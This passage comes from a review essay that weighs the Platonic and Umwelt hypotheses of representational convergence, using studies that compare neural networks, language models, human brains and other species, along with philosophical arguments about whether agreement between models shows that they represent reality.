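Linsley and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session cites their earlier finding that recent networks with human-level accuracy predict human perception and inferior temporal cortex no better than networks from a decade before. According to the abstract, networks have also become worse models of biology as their ImageNet scores have risen.

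The two groups disagree about whether alignment has levelled off or declined, but neither finds that it keeps rising. If it has levelled off below the noise ceiling, scaling up in the same way won't remove the remaining difference, though a different kind of training data might.

### Language models and the brain

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tested the Platonic hypothesis through a qualitative review of 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. They reasoned that if both models and brains represent reality, whatever makes models converge should also bring them closer to brains. Larger models and those trained on more tasks or on several modalities should therefore match brain activity better. The studies used different people, stimuli and measures, so the review gives no overall effect size or noise ceiling. Twenty-two of the studies used an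 encoding model as the measure.

Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount of accuracy. But Lin and colleagues suspected that larger models did better only because their vectors are longer, which gives the regression more numbers to work with. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions to measure only what training added. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

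In another of the studies, models trained on 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement in predicting text didn't improve the match. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports the prediction about size, though they acknowledge that not all of it does. The study with the tightest control for vector length found the opposite, so their conclusion is too generous. The evidence that training on several modalities improves the match is more consistent, though one study found a benefit in language and social regions but not in visual ones.

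Middle layers usually matched the brain better than final layers. López-Cardona and colleagues suggest that middle layers are closer to the structure of the world, while final layers specialise in the training objective. Specialisation in the final layers is equally compatible with the Umwelt hypothesis. Zada and colleagues compared models that were each trained on a single language. The models' representations were similar apart from a rotation, and more similar for related languages. This result is also equally compatible with the Umwelt hypothesis.

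### Telling noise, deficits and adaptations apart

A systematic difference supports the Umwelt hypothesis only if it is also adaptive, and showing that takes three kinds of evidence.

**Reliability.** The difference has to recur when researchers repeat the measurement. For animals and people, this means new scans or tests. A trained network normally gives the same vector for the same picture every time, so researchers have to train the same design again. If the difference then disappears, it was due to chance in training.

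The difference should vary with a specific constraint, such as the sensors, the training data or the task. Ideally, researchers would change only that constraint and see whether the representation changes with it.

The system should **benefit** from its own representation, meaning that it does better at its own task with that representation than with the alternative. Ecologists test for local adaptation in a similar way, by moving plants between two sites and checking whether each population does better at home. The table applies the same idea to two systems, A and B, using invented accuracy figures.

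| | A's task, A's representation | A's task, B's representation | B's task, A's representation | B's task, B's representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Deficit in B | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Adaptation | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

If B's representation is worse at both tasks, B has a deficit that more capacity or data may remove. Only the crossover in the last row shows that each representation suits the system that uses it. Researchers could run this test on networks by stitching, but for brains they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the same trait evolves whenever a species faces the same problem.

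### Pictures that expose the differences between networks and people

Networks and people respond more similarly to ordinary photographs than to stimuli designed to expose their differences. Feather and colleagues (2023) created model metamers, artificial stimuli that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound. If the network discarded the same details as people, people would recognise the metamer too. But people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all.

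Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some details for reasons unrelated to its task. By the test above, those quirks look like accidents of training. This is evidence against the Umwelt reading and fits the finding that unshared directions are rarely brain-like.

Golan and colleagues (2020) created controversial stimuli, pictures altered until two networks gave them different labels. If a person sees only one object in such a picture, at least one network must disagree with them, so people's answers show which network is the better model of human vision. The study used handwritten digits and small photographs. No network fully explained people's answers, but networks trained to learn how pictures are distributed did better than those trained only to label them. This suggests that a network's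 match with people is linked to its training objective. Because people's answers were the only standard, though, the difference looks more like a deficit in the labelling networks than an adaptation.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually saw a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". In a follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), they found that the best networks matched people's accuracy on many kinds of distorted picture but still made different mistakes from people. Networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they had been trained very differently.

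That consistency rules out noise and qualifies the view that whatever networks don't share with people is idiosyncratic, because these networks differ from people in the same way. The texture bias is also linked to a known constraint, the training pictures, since changing them can reduce it. Texture may be an efficient cue for sorting ImageNet photographs, in which case relying on it would be an adaptation to that task. But the follow-up also found that networks trained on far more pictures often made more human-like mistakes, so at least part of the difference was a deficit.

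All these results are from before 2025, and the networks were much smaller than current ones. Bosch and colleagues maintain that strong differences persist. They cite Gifford and colleagues (2026), who found that networks that predicted brain responses to natural scenes well failed on synthetic pictures unlike their training data. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found a similar failure with artificial objects, but a network with a deficit would also be expected to do badly on unfamiliar material.

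In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of dimensions to describe human similarity judgements and an image classifier. They found a difference on ordinary pictures too, with meaning dominating in people and visual appearance in the network. This is compatible with the finding that the dimensions most vision models share are about meaning, because a network can contain those dimensions and still give more weight to colour and texture. Mahner and colleagues didn't test whether this weighting helps the network to classify.

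A constraint may plausibly explain a difference between brains and networks, but the explanation may be untested. Human visual cortex has large areas that respond to bodies, but the network in Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, developed very few body-selective units. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains too few poses and social scenes. If so, training on more of these images would remove the difference, and there would be no reason to think that the network benefits from having so few body-selective units.

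### Networks that differ only by chance

Mehrer and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified pictures about equally well, but their middle and later layers differed substantially. Most of the difference was in how they arranged individual pictures within a category, while the average positions of the categories were well aligned. The training task rewards separating the categories but leaves the arrangement within them largely unconstrained.

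Bosch and colleagues include differences caused by random starting weights among the systematic differences that support their view. This is their weakest example. The networks had the same architecture, data and objective, so the hypothesis predicts that they will agree. Each network's arrangement is stable once training ends, but a new run produces a different one. All the networks also performed about equally well, so there is no sign that any of them benefited from its arrangement.

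The result also poses a difficulty for the Platonic hypothesis, because it shows that one task can have many equally good solutions. Huh and colleagues would answer that the task was too easy, and that training on more tasks would also determine how networks arrange items within categories. If they are right, networks trained on broader data should differ less from run to run.

If two networks of the same design have a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.7, a score of 0.7 between networks of different designs is no evidence that design matters. Researchers need several training runs of each design to separate the effect of design from the variation between runs.

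### Differences between species

Bosch and colleagues have a much stronger case for animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass, and migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, which people couldn't do even with more brain capacity. Such traits are typical of a whole species, so they aren't noise. The moth's neurons are linked to navigation, and they plainly benefit an insect that travels at night.

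But most of these examples involve different senses. Huh and colleagues accept that systems can't align on information that only one of them receives, so a magnetic sense isn't evidence against their Platonic hypothesis. Their exemption for narrow systems may also cover the moth's compass. The examples show that adaptation shapes representations, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

Species that receive similar information but use it differently are more relevant. Bosch and colleagues note that representations differ even between species that evolved in overlapping environments. They also cite a 2020 comparison in which patterns of functional connectivity, meaning which brain regions are active together, reflected how closely species are related. They infer that evolutionary distance predicts how similar two species' representations are.

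That inference goes too far, because connectivity describes which brain regions work together, not how any region organizes its representations of objects. Related species also resemble each other simply because they inherited the same basic brain structure, so a link with evolutionary distance doesn't show that the differences are useful. A better test would compare distantly related species that live in similar ways and closely related species that live differently. If way of life predicted alignment better than ancestry did, that would support the Umwelt hypothesis.

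Closely related species can also have very similar visual responses. *Monkey See, Model Knew* used vision and language models to predict the visual responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. The models succeeded and failed in much the same pattern for both species, even though macaques have no language. A language model's ability to predict responses in human visual cortex therefore needn't mean that language has shaped that cortex. Both hypotheses can explain the result, because people and macaques have similar eyes and look at a similar world.

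### Differences between individuals

The translation between eight people's brain data showed that people's representations have much in common. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) describes evidence that people who see the same natural material have similar patterns of brain activity, but differ considerably in basic abilities such as detecting motion or contrast. These differences are linked to the anatomy and function of their visual cortex.

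Habits of looking are one source of variation. Borovska and de Haas (2024), in *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, found that the more two people differed in where they looked when viewing the same material, the more their visual representations diverged. Looking is an action that changes the input, much as in von Uexküll's functional cycle, so two people in front of the same picture don't receive quite the same information. The study links differences in representation to a constraint on what each person takes in, but it doesn't show that each person's way of looking, or the representation that goes with it, is best for that person.

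Learning to read provides better evidence of a benefit. Bosch and colleagues cite studies in which reading, and even extensive childhood experience with Pokémon characters, produced new specialised areas in visual cortex. A printed page sends the same light to the eye before and after someone learns to read, but the person gains a useful skill, and the specialised area appears along with it.

A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reasonably reply that a reader has just learned one more task, and that anyone who learned the same tasks would develop similar representations. But this reply holds only if capable systems end up with nearly the same tasks.

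Other individual differences that Bosch and colleagues list are systematic but not clearly adaptive. Colour blindness is stable and has a known cause in the eye, but for most purposes it is a deficit. The photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold revealed real differences in perception, but neither group is known to have benefited from how it saw the dress.

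The Umwelt reading is well established for specialised senses and plausible for acquired skills such as reading. Researchers have shown that differences between networks and people are reliable and sometimes linked to training, but they have not shown the crossover that would separate an adaptation from a deficit. The Umwelt reading is probably wrong for differences due to random starting weights. The two hypotheses disagree most about capable systems that receive the same information for different purposes, and there the evidence from brains is compatible with both.

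## Experiments that change what a system senses or is trained to do

Existing networks usually differ in several ways. CLIP and DINOv2, for example, differ in training data and objective, so either difference could explain why one network aligns better with language. To separate such causes, researchers have to change one constraint and hold the others fixed.

The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that each change in what a system senses or is trained to do will shift its representation in a specific direction. For instance, a network trained on satellite pictures should match human vision less well than an otherwise identical network trained on street scenes. The Platonic hypothesis is compatible with such a shift in a small or narrowly trained network, but predicts that the shift will shrink as networks grow and learn more.

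Telling the two apart therefore takes at least four networks, a small and a large one for each kind of training. Few experiments have this design. An experiment with networks of only one size can show that a constraint matters, but not whether it would still matter in a more capable system.

### Information that only one input carries

In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) created artificial data in which they controlled what two modalities had in common. Each item had shared features, which appeared in both modalities, and private features, which appeared in only one. They scrambled the second modality with a non-linear function that preserved its information, then trained separate networks to predict a label from each modality.

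The label always depended on the same number of features, but the team varied how many of them were shared. As the label depended more on private features, the highest CKA score between any two networks fell.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each network represents, with equal weight, exactly those features that the label depends on and its own input contains. If s of them are shared and the two networks also use u₁ and u₂ private features, then

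CKA = s / √((s + u₁)(s + u₂))

The score is 1 for a label that depends on eight shared features, 4/6 (0.67) for one that depends on four shared features and two private ones on each side, and 2/5 (0.4) for one that depends on two shared and three private on each side. Larger networks can't raise these scores by learning each other's private features, because their inputs don't contain them.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also varied the depth of the second network from one to ten layers. When the label depended mostly on shared features, deeper networks were better at undoing the scrambling, and alignment rose. When it depended mostly on private features, extra depth still improved accuracy but no longer reliably improved alignment. This is one of the few experiments that varied both a constraint and capacity, and the constraint still had an effect as capacity increased. But the networks were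 tiny, and the weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis also predicts that shared information limits alignment.

The result is harder to reconcile with that version because both inputs contained all the shared features throughout the experiment, and only the label's dependence on them changed. The networks could have represented the shared features anyway, but alignment fell when the label depended less on them. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis can answer that predicting one label is a narrow task, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

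The team ran a similar test on the pictures and captions from the 2024 comparison, deleting some characters in each caption and replacing some pixels in each picture with noise. Alignment between language models and DINOv2 fell. With 5 per cent of the input damaged, better language models were still clearly better aligned, but at 25 per cent the relationship disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the results from artificial data, because deleting characters destroys shared information and produces text unlike anything the models trained on.

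A standard formula, which *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) uses, divides the information that two inputs give about a task into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the information that both inputs contain, U₁ is what only the first contains, U₂ is what only the second contains, and S is what appears only when they are combined. Sarcasm can depend on S, because cheerful words and a flat voice may be sarcastic only together. Only R gives two separately trained networks a shared basis for forming similar representations.

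Results on real data fit this account fairly well. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's accuracy and its alignment with the other modality. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.97 for pictures of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, which share nearly all the useful information. They were between −0.15 and −0.37 for videos labelled with emotions, and between 0.01 and 0.53 for a sarcasm dataset. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't always bring greater alignment, even when networks learn to predict the same labels.

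### Giving trained models more to work with

If alignment is low because models lack information, giving them more should raise it. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this without retraining any model, using 1,024 video clips of about ten seconds, each with ten captions by different people. Vision models received one or more frames from each clip, and language models one or more of its captions.

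With one frame and one caption, the best neighbour score was about 0.21. Going from one caption to ten raised scores by 60 per cent on average, and the best combinations of frames and captions came close to 0.4. The team fitted the formula

score = S∞ − C_f · (frames)^−α − C_c · (captions)^−β

in which S∞ is the score that a pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions. For VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, S∞ was 0.41. With 16 frames, the formula gives 0.26 for one caption and 0.38 for ten, so further data would add very little. For DINOv2, the limit was 0.37.

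Much of the disagreement in the 2024 comparison therefore came from poor inputs, as the tests with longer captions also suggest. But the curve flattens far below 1. That limit is extrapolated from one pair of models and one kind of data, and ten people describing the same clip may all leave out the same things. The higher scores were also measured on a pool of 1,024 items, and Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement in a pool of that size can be coarse.

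Another test by Zhu and colleagues suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. They used 180 artificial videos in which one coloured circle appears before or after another, with captions that fully state the order. Language models placed "a red circle appears after a blue circle" closest to "a blue circle appears after a red circle", which means the opposite, and farther from "a blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same. Video models ranked these neighbours differently. The language models' vectors reflected the words more than the order of events. The team averaged each model's vectors over the whole caption, which may have hidden some of the model's knowledge of order.

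Among video models trained without text, those that aligned better with language were also better at recognising actions and estimating depth. Alignment was only weakly related to how well the models followed individual points through a video. Captions seldom describe the path of a single point, so a model can do this task well without becoming more like a language model.

### Three-dimensional shapes

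Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, trained networks on three-dimensional shapes alone, represented as clouds of points, and compared them with text encoders. The highest CKA score was 0.12, whereas Huh and colleagues had found scores of about 0.30 to 0.48 between vision and language models. The 0.12 came from a comparison with CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from pictures as well as words. The same shape network scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, which had learned only from text.

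More complex shape networks didn't align better than a simple one, but this is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The networks had about 800,000 shapes to learn from, while leading vision models have far more pictures. Uncalibrated CKA scores from different studies are also hard to compare.

Hadgi and colleagues then used 30,000 shapes with captions to find the 50 directions in each space that correlated best across the two. With only those directions, the best pair of models correctly matched 31 per cent of 500 shapes to their captions, up from 16 per cent (chance would give 0.2 per cent). In the full shape space, a computer chip was close to other objects shaped like stacks of squares, while in the reduced space a sheep was close to other animals.

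The shape networks had evidently learned something about what objects are, but their representations gave more weight to geometry. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts this partial alignment, although the method specifically looks for whatever two spaces share. The result also doesn't show that the weighting would stay the same with more data.

### Street scenes, satellites and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of the effect of training data in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of one self-supervised vision model, DINOv3, from scratch and measured how well each version predicted people's brain responses to photographs. Their main score is the correlation between an encoding model's predictions and the measured fMRI responses, averaged over voxels.

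Larger networks scored consistently but only slightly higher, from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. Training had a larger effect, raising the score of the largest version, with seven billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09. That network reached half its final score after about 2 per cent of its training. It came to match early visual areas first and took much longer to match prefrontal areas.

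Raugel and colleagues trained three 300-million-parameter networks on ten million images each to isolate the effect of the training images. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the human brain during training. The researchers attribute this to simple visual patterns that occur in all three kinds of image. But the network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in most regions, including the first visual area of the cortex.

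Each hypothesis can explain part of this result. The shared improvement looks like convergence from very different data, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts the advantage of ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects would grow with scale, because the team varied the kind of image at only one network size.

Another problem is that the people in the scanner saw ordinary photographs, and only one of the three networks was trained on such pictures. The other two may have done worse simply because the test pictures were unlike their training data. Researchers could check this by also scanning people while they look at satellite and cell images, ideally including experts in interpreting them.

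### Learning to see as a child does

Newborns see blurred, pale images with little contrast, whereas networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered the training pictures to imitate how human perception of detail, colour and contrast develops from birth to age 25. They kept the architecture, the training objective and the subjects of the pictures the same.

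The team measured shape bias with conflicting pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin. The score is the share of decisions that follow shape, and adults score about 0.96. A standard network scored 0.34, and the version with the strongest developmental training scored 0.90. The benefit came mainly from contrast:

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
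| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Showing the same degrees of blur, colour and contrast in random order produced a weaker shape bias, so order mattered as well as content. Developmental training also increased shape bias in eight other architectures. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports related benefits for self-supervised networks trained on videos, including greater robustness to distorted images.

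Lu and colleagues found almost the same effect with 280,000 training pictures as with 1.5 million. For the version that balanced shape bias against accuracy, shape bias was 0.50 higher than with standard training in the smaller collection and 0.49 higher in the larger one. Much larger models with standard training also had a lower shape bias than the models trained this way. But 1.5 million pictures is a small collection by current standards, and nobody has applied this training to a leading model.

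The study is less helpful on whether the original texture bias is an adaptation. The mildest developmental training doubled shape bias to 0.70 and also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 63 to 65 per cent, so at least part of the texture bias was a deficit for the network's own task. Raising shape bias further to 0.83 cut accuracy by about four percentage points compared with standard training, which suggests a trade-off beyond some point. Shape bias is also measured from the network's choices, and similar choices don't guarantee similar representations. Tim Kietzmann, who co-wrote the study, also helped to formulate the Umwelt hypothesis, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

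### Changing the objective

Research on training objectives is less conclusive. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether models that represent one set of pictures similarly also do so for another. For example, two models might represent photographs of animals similarly but photographs of buildings differently. The study finds that the training objective is crucial to how consistent the similarity is across datasets. It was more consistent for self-supervised vision models than for models trained to label pictures or match them with text.

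An alignment score from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how alike two models are in general. This bears on the Platonic hypothesis, under which the training objective should matter less as models improve. But models with different objectives often differ in other ways too, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the objective as cleanly as Raugel and colleagues isolated the effect of the kind of image.

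Bosch and colleagues give a plainer example, in which a network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours. That is surely true, but the two networks are also trained on different pictures, and both have narrow tasks. A more informative experiment would train networks of several sizes on the same pictures for different purposes, then broaden each network's range of tasks while keeping the ranges different.

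### Concepts learned from words alone

Text-only language models are trained without sensory input or physical movement. Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared models' ratings of words with people's ratings. The ratings agreed most on features that don't depend on the senses or the body, such as how pleasant something is, less on sensory features, and least on features related to movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

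These results fall in the order one would expect if missing senses and a missing body left gaps in the models' concepts. The order also fits the weaker Platonic hypothesis, since people may rarely write down what a movement feels like. Huh and colleagues found a roughly human layout of colours in language models, so text can convey some sensory structure. Ratings may also miss things that a model represents but doesn't use in its answers.

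### Eyes that evolve with their tasks

In all these experiments, people chose what each network received. Animals partly determine their own input by moving and, over generations, by evolving new sense organs. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) describes simulations by Tiwary and colleagues in which agents' eyes, neural processing and behaviour evolve together. The agents evolved different visual systems depending on whether they had to find their way, tell food from poison or track a target.

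This weakens the distinction between having different information and having different goals. If agents' goals determine which sensors they develop, then different goals produce the difference in information that Huh and colleagues exempt from their hypothesis. As with the bee, a larger brain wouldn't necessarily remove that difference.

Agents may also need little information to perform a task well. *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras* (2024) tested simulated agents on eight active tasks, including navigating scanned buildings. Agents with a handful of well-placed light sensors often performed nearly as well as agents with a camera, even though they had no access to most of what a camera-based agent could represent.

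Neither result refutes the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns general systems. An agent that had to navigate, choose food and track targets might need an eye suited to all three tasks, and two such agents might develop similar eyes. The studies also measured only the agents' eyes and performance, so they don't show how closely the agents' internal representations aligned.

### Agreement among models of matter

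The best evidence for convergence outside human perception comes from chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses five datasets to compare large models trained on molecules, materials and proteins. Although the models differ in input type, architecture and training task, their representations were significantly aligned, and became more alike as the models' performance improved. The study suggests that the models learn a common representation of physical reality.

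This seriously challenges the claim that models agree because they share a human-centred Umwelt, since nobody sees the arrangement of atoms in a protein and the models don't learn everyday object categories. Better models also agree more, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

But the models share other constraints. Many learn to predict related physical quantities, such as energies and forces, and much of their training data comes from the same family of approximate quantum-mechanical calculations. Under Bosch and colleagues' account, this overlap would explain the agreement. The study compares existing models, so it can't rule out that explanation.

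On structures like those in their training data, strong models agreed closely, while weaker models diverged from the strong ones and from one another. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. High alignment can therefore mean that models have lost the same distinctions, so researchers need to check what the representations contain as well as how similar they are.

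### Which effects persist with scale?

| Constraint | Effect of changing it | Evidence about scale |
|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the task | Less shared information lowered the highest possible alignment | The effect persisted in networks of up to ten layers |
| Kind of training image | Satellite and cell images gave a poorer match with human brains | One network size only |
| Visual development | Child-like training greatly increased shape bias | The effect was nearly the same with five times as many pictures |
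| Objective | Models differed in how consistently they agreed across datasets | No clean test at several sizes |
| Tasks of an active agent | Simulated agents evolved different visual systems | No test of whether representations converge as agents become more capable |

Limits on shared information have the clearest support, but both hypotheses predict them. Among the constraints that could separate the hypotheses, visual development had the largest measured effect, although a change in shape bias isn't directly comparable with a change in a brain score. The effects of development and information persisted where researchers varied scale, but they tested only a small range. In Gokce and colleagues' comparison of vision models, however, architecture's influence on brain alignment shrank with more training, so the constraints may not all behave in the same way.

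Several important experiments have yet to be done. Training the models of smell and echolocation that Bosch and colleagues propose would show whether networks converge when their input resembles neither photographs nor text. Researchers could also repeat the experiment on satellite and cell images with far more images and networks of several sizes, up to billions of parameters. The most direct test of the central disagreement would place agents with identical sensors in the same world, give them different goals and gradually increase their capacity. If their representations grew more alike while their goals remained different, that would be strong evidence against the Umwelt hypothesis. If the representations stayed different, and each agent did better with its own than with another's, proponents of the Platonic hypothesis would have to explain why ability alone had not made them converge.

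## Whether agreement between models shows that they represent reality

If researchers found two models in close agreement, they would still need an argument to conclude that the models represent reality. Students who copy from the same faulty textbook also agree. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth. The step from agreement to reality has roughly this form:

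1. Separately trained models agree.
2. Their agreement must have a common cause.
3. The best candidate for that cause is the structure of the world.
4. Therefore, the models represent the structure of the world.

The first premise is only partly true. Vision and language models share broad groupings but much less of the fine detail, so the argument could at most show that they represent the world's coarse structure.

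The second premise is plausible, since calibration by shuffling rules out chance. But the training method could be part of the common cause. It can't be all of it, because calibration would remove any similarity that came only from the method. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) compares training methods to a program that packs texts, pictures and spreadsheets into the same kind of ZIP file. Contrastive training, for instance, pulls matching items together and spreads the rest over a sphere, which may make any two networks easier to map onto each other.

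### Human photographs and human categories

Bosch and colleagues challenge the third premise. They propose a different common cause, the human-centred Umwelt shared by all the models compared so far. People took the photographs, mostly in places where people live, and named the categories that networks learn. Researchers design even label-free methods to produce representations that suit human tasks. Many architectures process a picture in a hierarchy of stages and preserve its spatial layout, as the human visual system does. Huh and colleagues' own caution about researchers' preferences supports this objection.

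The recording equipment adds to the bias. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras capture only the wavelengths people can see, about 380 to 780 nanometres, and usually from human eye level. Image compression discards details people seldom notice, and audio formats suit human hearing. All the data also come from one planet, so nobody knows whether the representations of an intelligence from elsewhere would align with ours.

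Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | shared reality) / P(agreement | shared human choices)

Suppose agreement has a probability of 0.9 if models recover a shared reality and 0.8 if they merely share human choices. Observing agreement then multiplies the odds that they recover a shared reality by only about 1.1. If the second probability were 0.3, the odds would triple. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why agreement among models of molecules and proteins is more informative than agreement among models of everyday photographs. Shared human choices are less likely to produce agreement about molecules and proteins, although models of them share other constraints.

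However, both explanations can be true. People's choices about what to photograph and describe can explain why models represent dogs and ignore infrared light, while real similarities between animals, such as dogs and wolves, help explain why pictures and captions relate them in similar ways. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that every capable system would reach the same representation than against the claim that current models have learned something true.

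### Dragons, and what counts as reality

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure, but deny that this structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. They separate five claims: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents reality at the most fundamental level. Models could become more accurate without agreeing more, for example if each corrected different mistakes.

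One of Ramidi and Scharp's objections is to the idea that models converge on the probability distribution over events. Huh and colleagues write that knowing this distribution "would constitute a world model". Ramidi and Scharp reply that the distribution generates the events, so it isn't a model of them, and representations can't converge on something that isn't a representation. Saying that knowledge of the distribution is the model would help only if networks literally know things.

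This objection identifies some loose wording but does little to weaken the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues also say that networks converge on a representation of the distribution, and their derivation from pointwise mutual information (PMI) specifies one. Weather maps could likewise converge on the most accurate map while remaining representations of the weather.

Agreement between models is harder to explain by reality when they represent something that doesn't exist, such as a dragon. An English language model places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", a Portuguese one places "dragão" near "serpente" and "monstro", and vision models place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters. Huh and colleagues could reply that their broad definition of an event covers dragon stories. But "reality" would then include human culture, and a system that had never encountered the stories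 would have no reason to share that part of the representation.

Ramidi and Scharp also use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because we define it using "green" and "blue". Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally complicated definition of "green". The puzzle is another reason to doubt the argument from simplicity, because networks that start with the same concepts could agree for that reason alone.

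Their own explanation is that people experience certain things together, such as mountains, trails and camping, and so write about and photograph them together. Models of words and pictures then learn the same patterns. On this explanation, the world shapes the models through human experience, which is close to the Umwelt hypothesis. The models could still be accurate, because a statistical model of events can be accurate without describing anything fundamental. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument requires only such a statistical model.

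### What makes a state represent a dog?

Landau and Keren hold that correlation can't settle what a state represents. They base this view on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about theories that explain a mental state's content by its causes.

Suppose a direction in a vision network's activation space becomes active when the network receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives a picture of a badly lit horse. We could say that the direction represents dogs and the network has made a mistake, or that it represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and the network is right. If a state represents whatever activates it, the second kind of description is always correct, so no network can misrepresent anything.

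Agreement between two networks doesn't show what either one represents. If both place a badly lit horse among the dogs, they may represent dogs and have misclassified the horse, or they may represent a category that includes dogs and badly lit horses and have classified it correctly. Their alignment score is the same in either case. The score also can't show whether the networks represent the dog, the light it reflects or the resulting pattern of pixels.

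Teleosemantics, an influential response to Fodor, ties a state's content to its function. If a brain state evolved to guide an animal's behaviour towards dogs, it is in error when a horse triggers it. Networks have no such evolutionary history, and neither does the copy in a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person. On classical teleosemantics, the copy's states represent nothing because they have no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that they represent nothing at first, but argues that they would gain content as the copy learned from success and failure. Training might give a network's states content in the same way.

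What a state represents would then depend on what training rewards. A network that learns from labels is penalised for calling a horse a dog, so its state may represent dogs, or perhaps whatever people label as dogs. A language model is penalised for predicting the wrong word, so the corresponding state may represent which words are likely to come next. Two states could therefore have the same position in two aligned geometries but represent different things.

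Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Their objection means that we can't infer what models represent directly from alignment scores, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent reality. They recommend tracing how later parts of a network use a state in particular tasks. They also treat the inflated scores that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical form of the disjunction problem, but the two problems are different, because even a perfectly calibrated score, with chance similarity removed, can't settle what a state represents.

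### Realism and pragmatism

Realists about world models hold that the world has a structure independent of any observer, and that a good model matches it. Pragmatists judge a model by how well it serves a system's goals. In Bosch and colleagues' example, a hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is and what it can do to catch it, but not the position of every particle. Pragmatists therefore expect different purposes to call for different, equally good models.

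Bosch and colleagues recommend pragmatism to neuroscientists because it fits the field's usual work, which relates brains to environments, goals and behaviour without asking about objective truth. That is a good reason for neuroscientists to leave questions about objective truth aside, but it doesn't answer them.

Realists have a strong reply, which is that truth explains why a representation is useful. A representation may help with a single task through a lucky shortcut, but if it helps with thousands of tasks, including some that nobody considered during training, its success would be a remarkable coincidence unless it matched the world in some way. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that a representation of reality is useful for any task grounded in reality. They also suggest that larger models should make fewer false statements, given sufficiently complete and varied data. Researchers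 could test this prediction without measuring agreement between models.

But a representation can be successful when it is only partly true. A typical metro map shows the order of the stations and where the lines cross, but it distorts the distances, so it is useful for planning a train journey and misleading for planning a walk. Pragmatists can also accept that partial truth explains success. Bosch and colleagues themselves suggest that vision and language models agree because both must represent the same coarse causal structure, and that structure is part of the world. The remaining disagreement is about whether a wider range of tasks would eventually make all models' representations the same.

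### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

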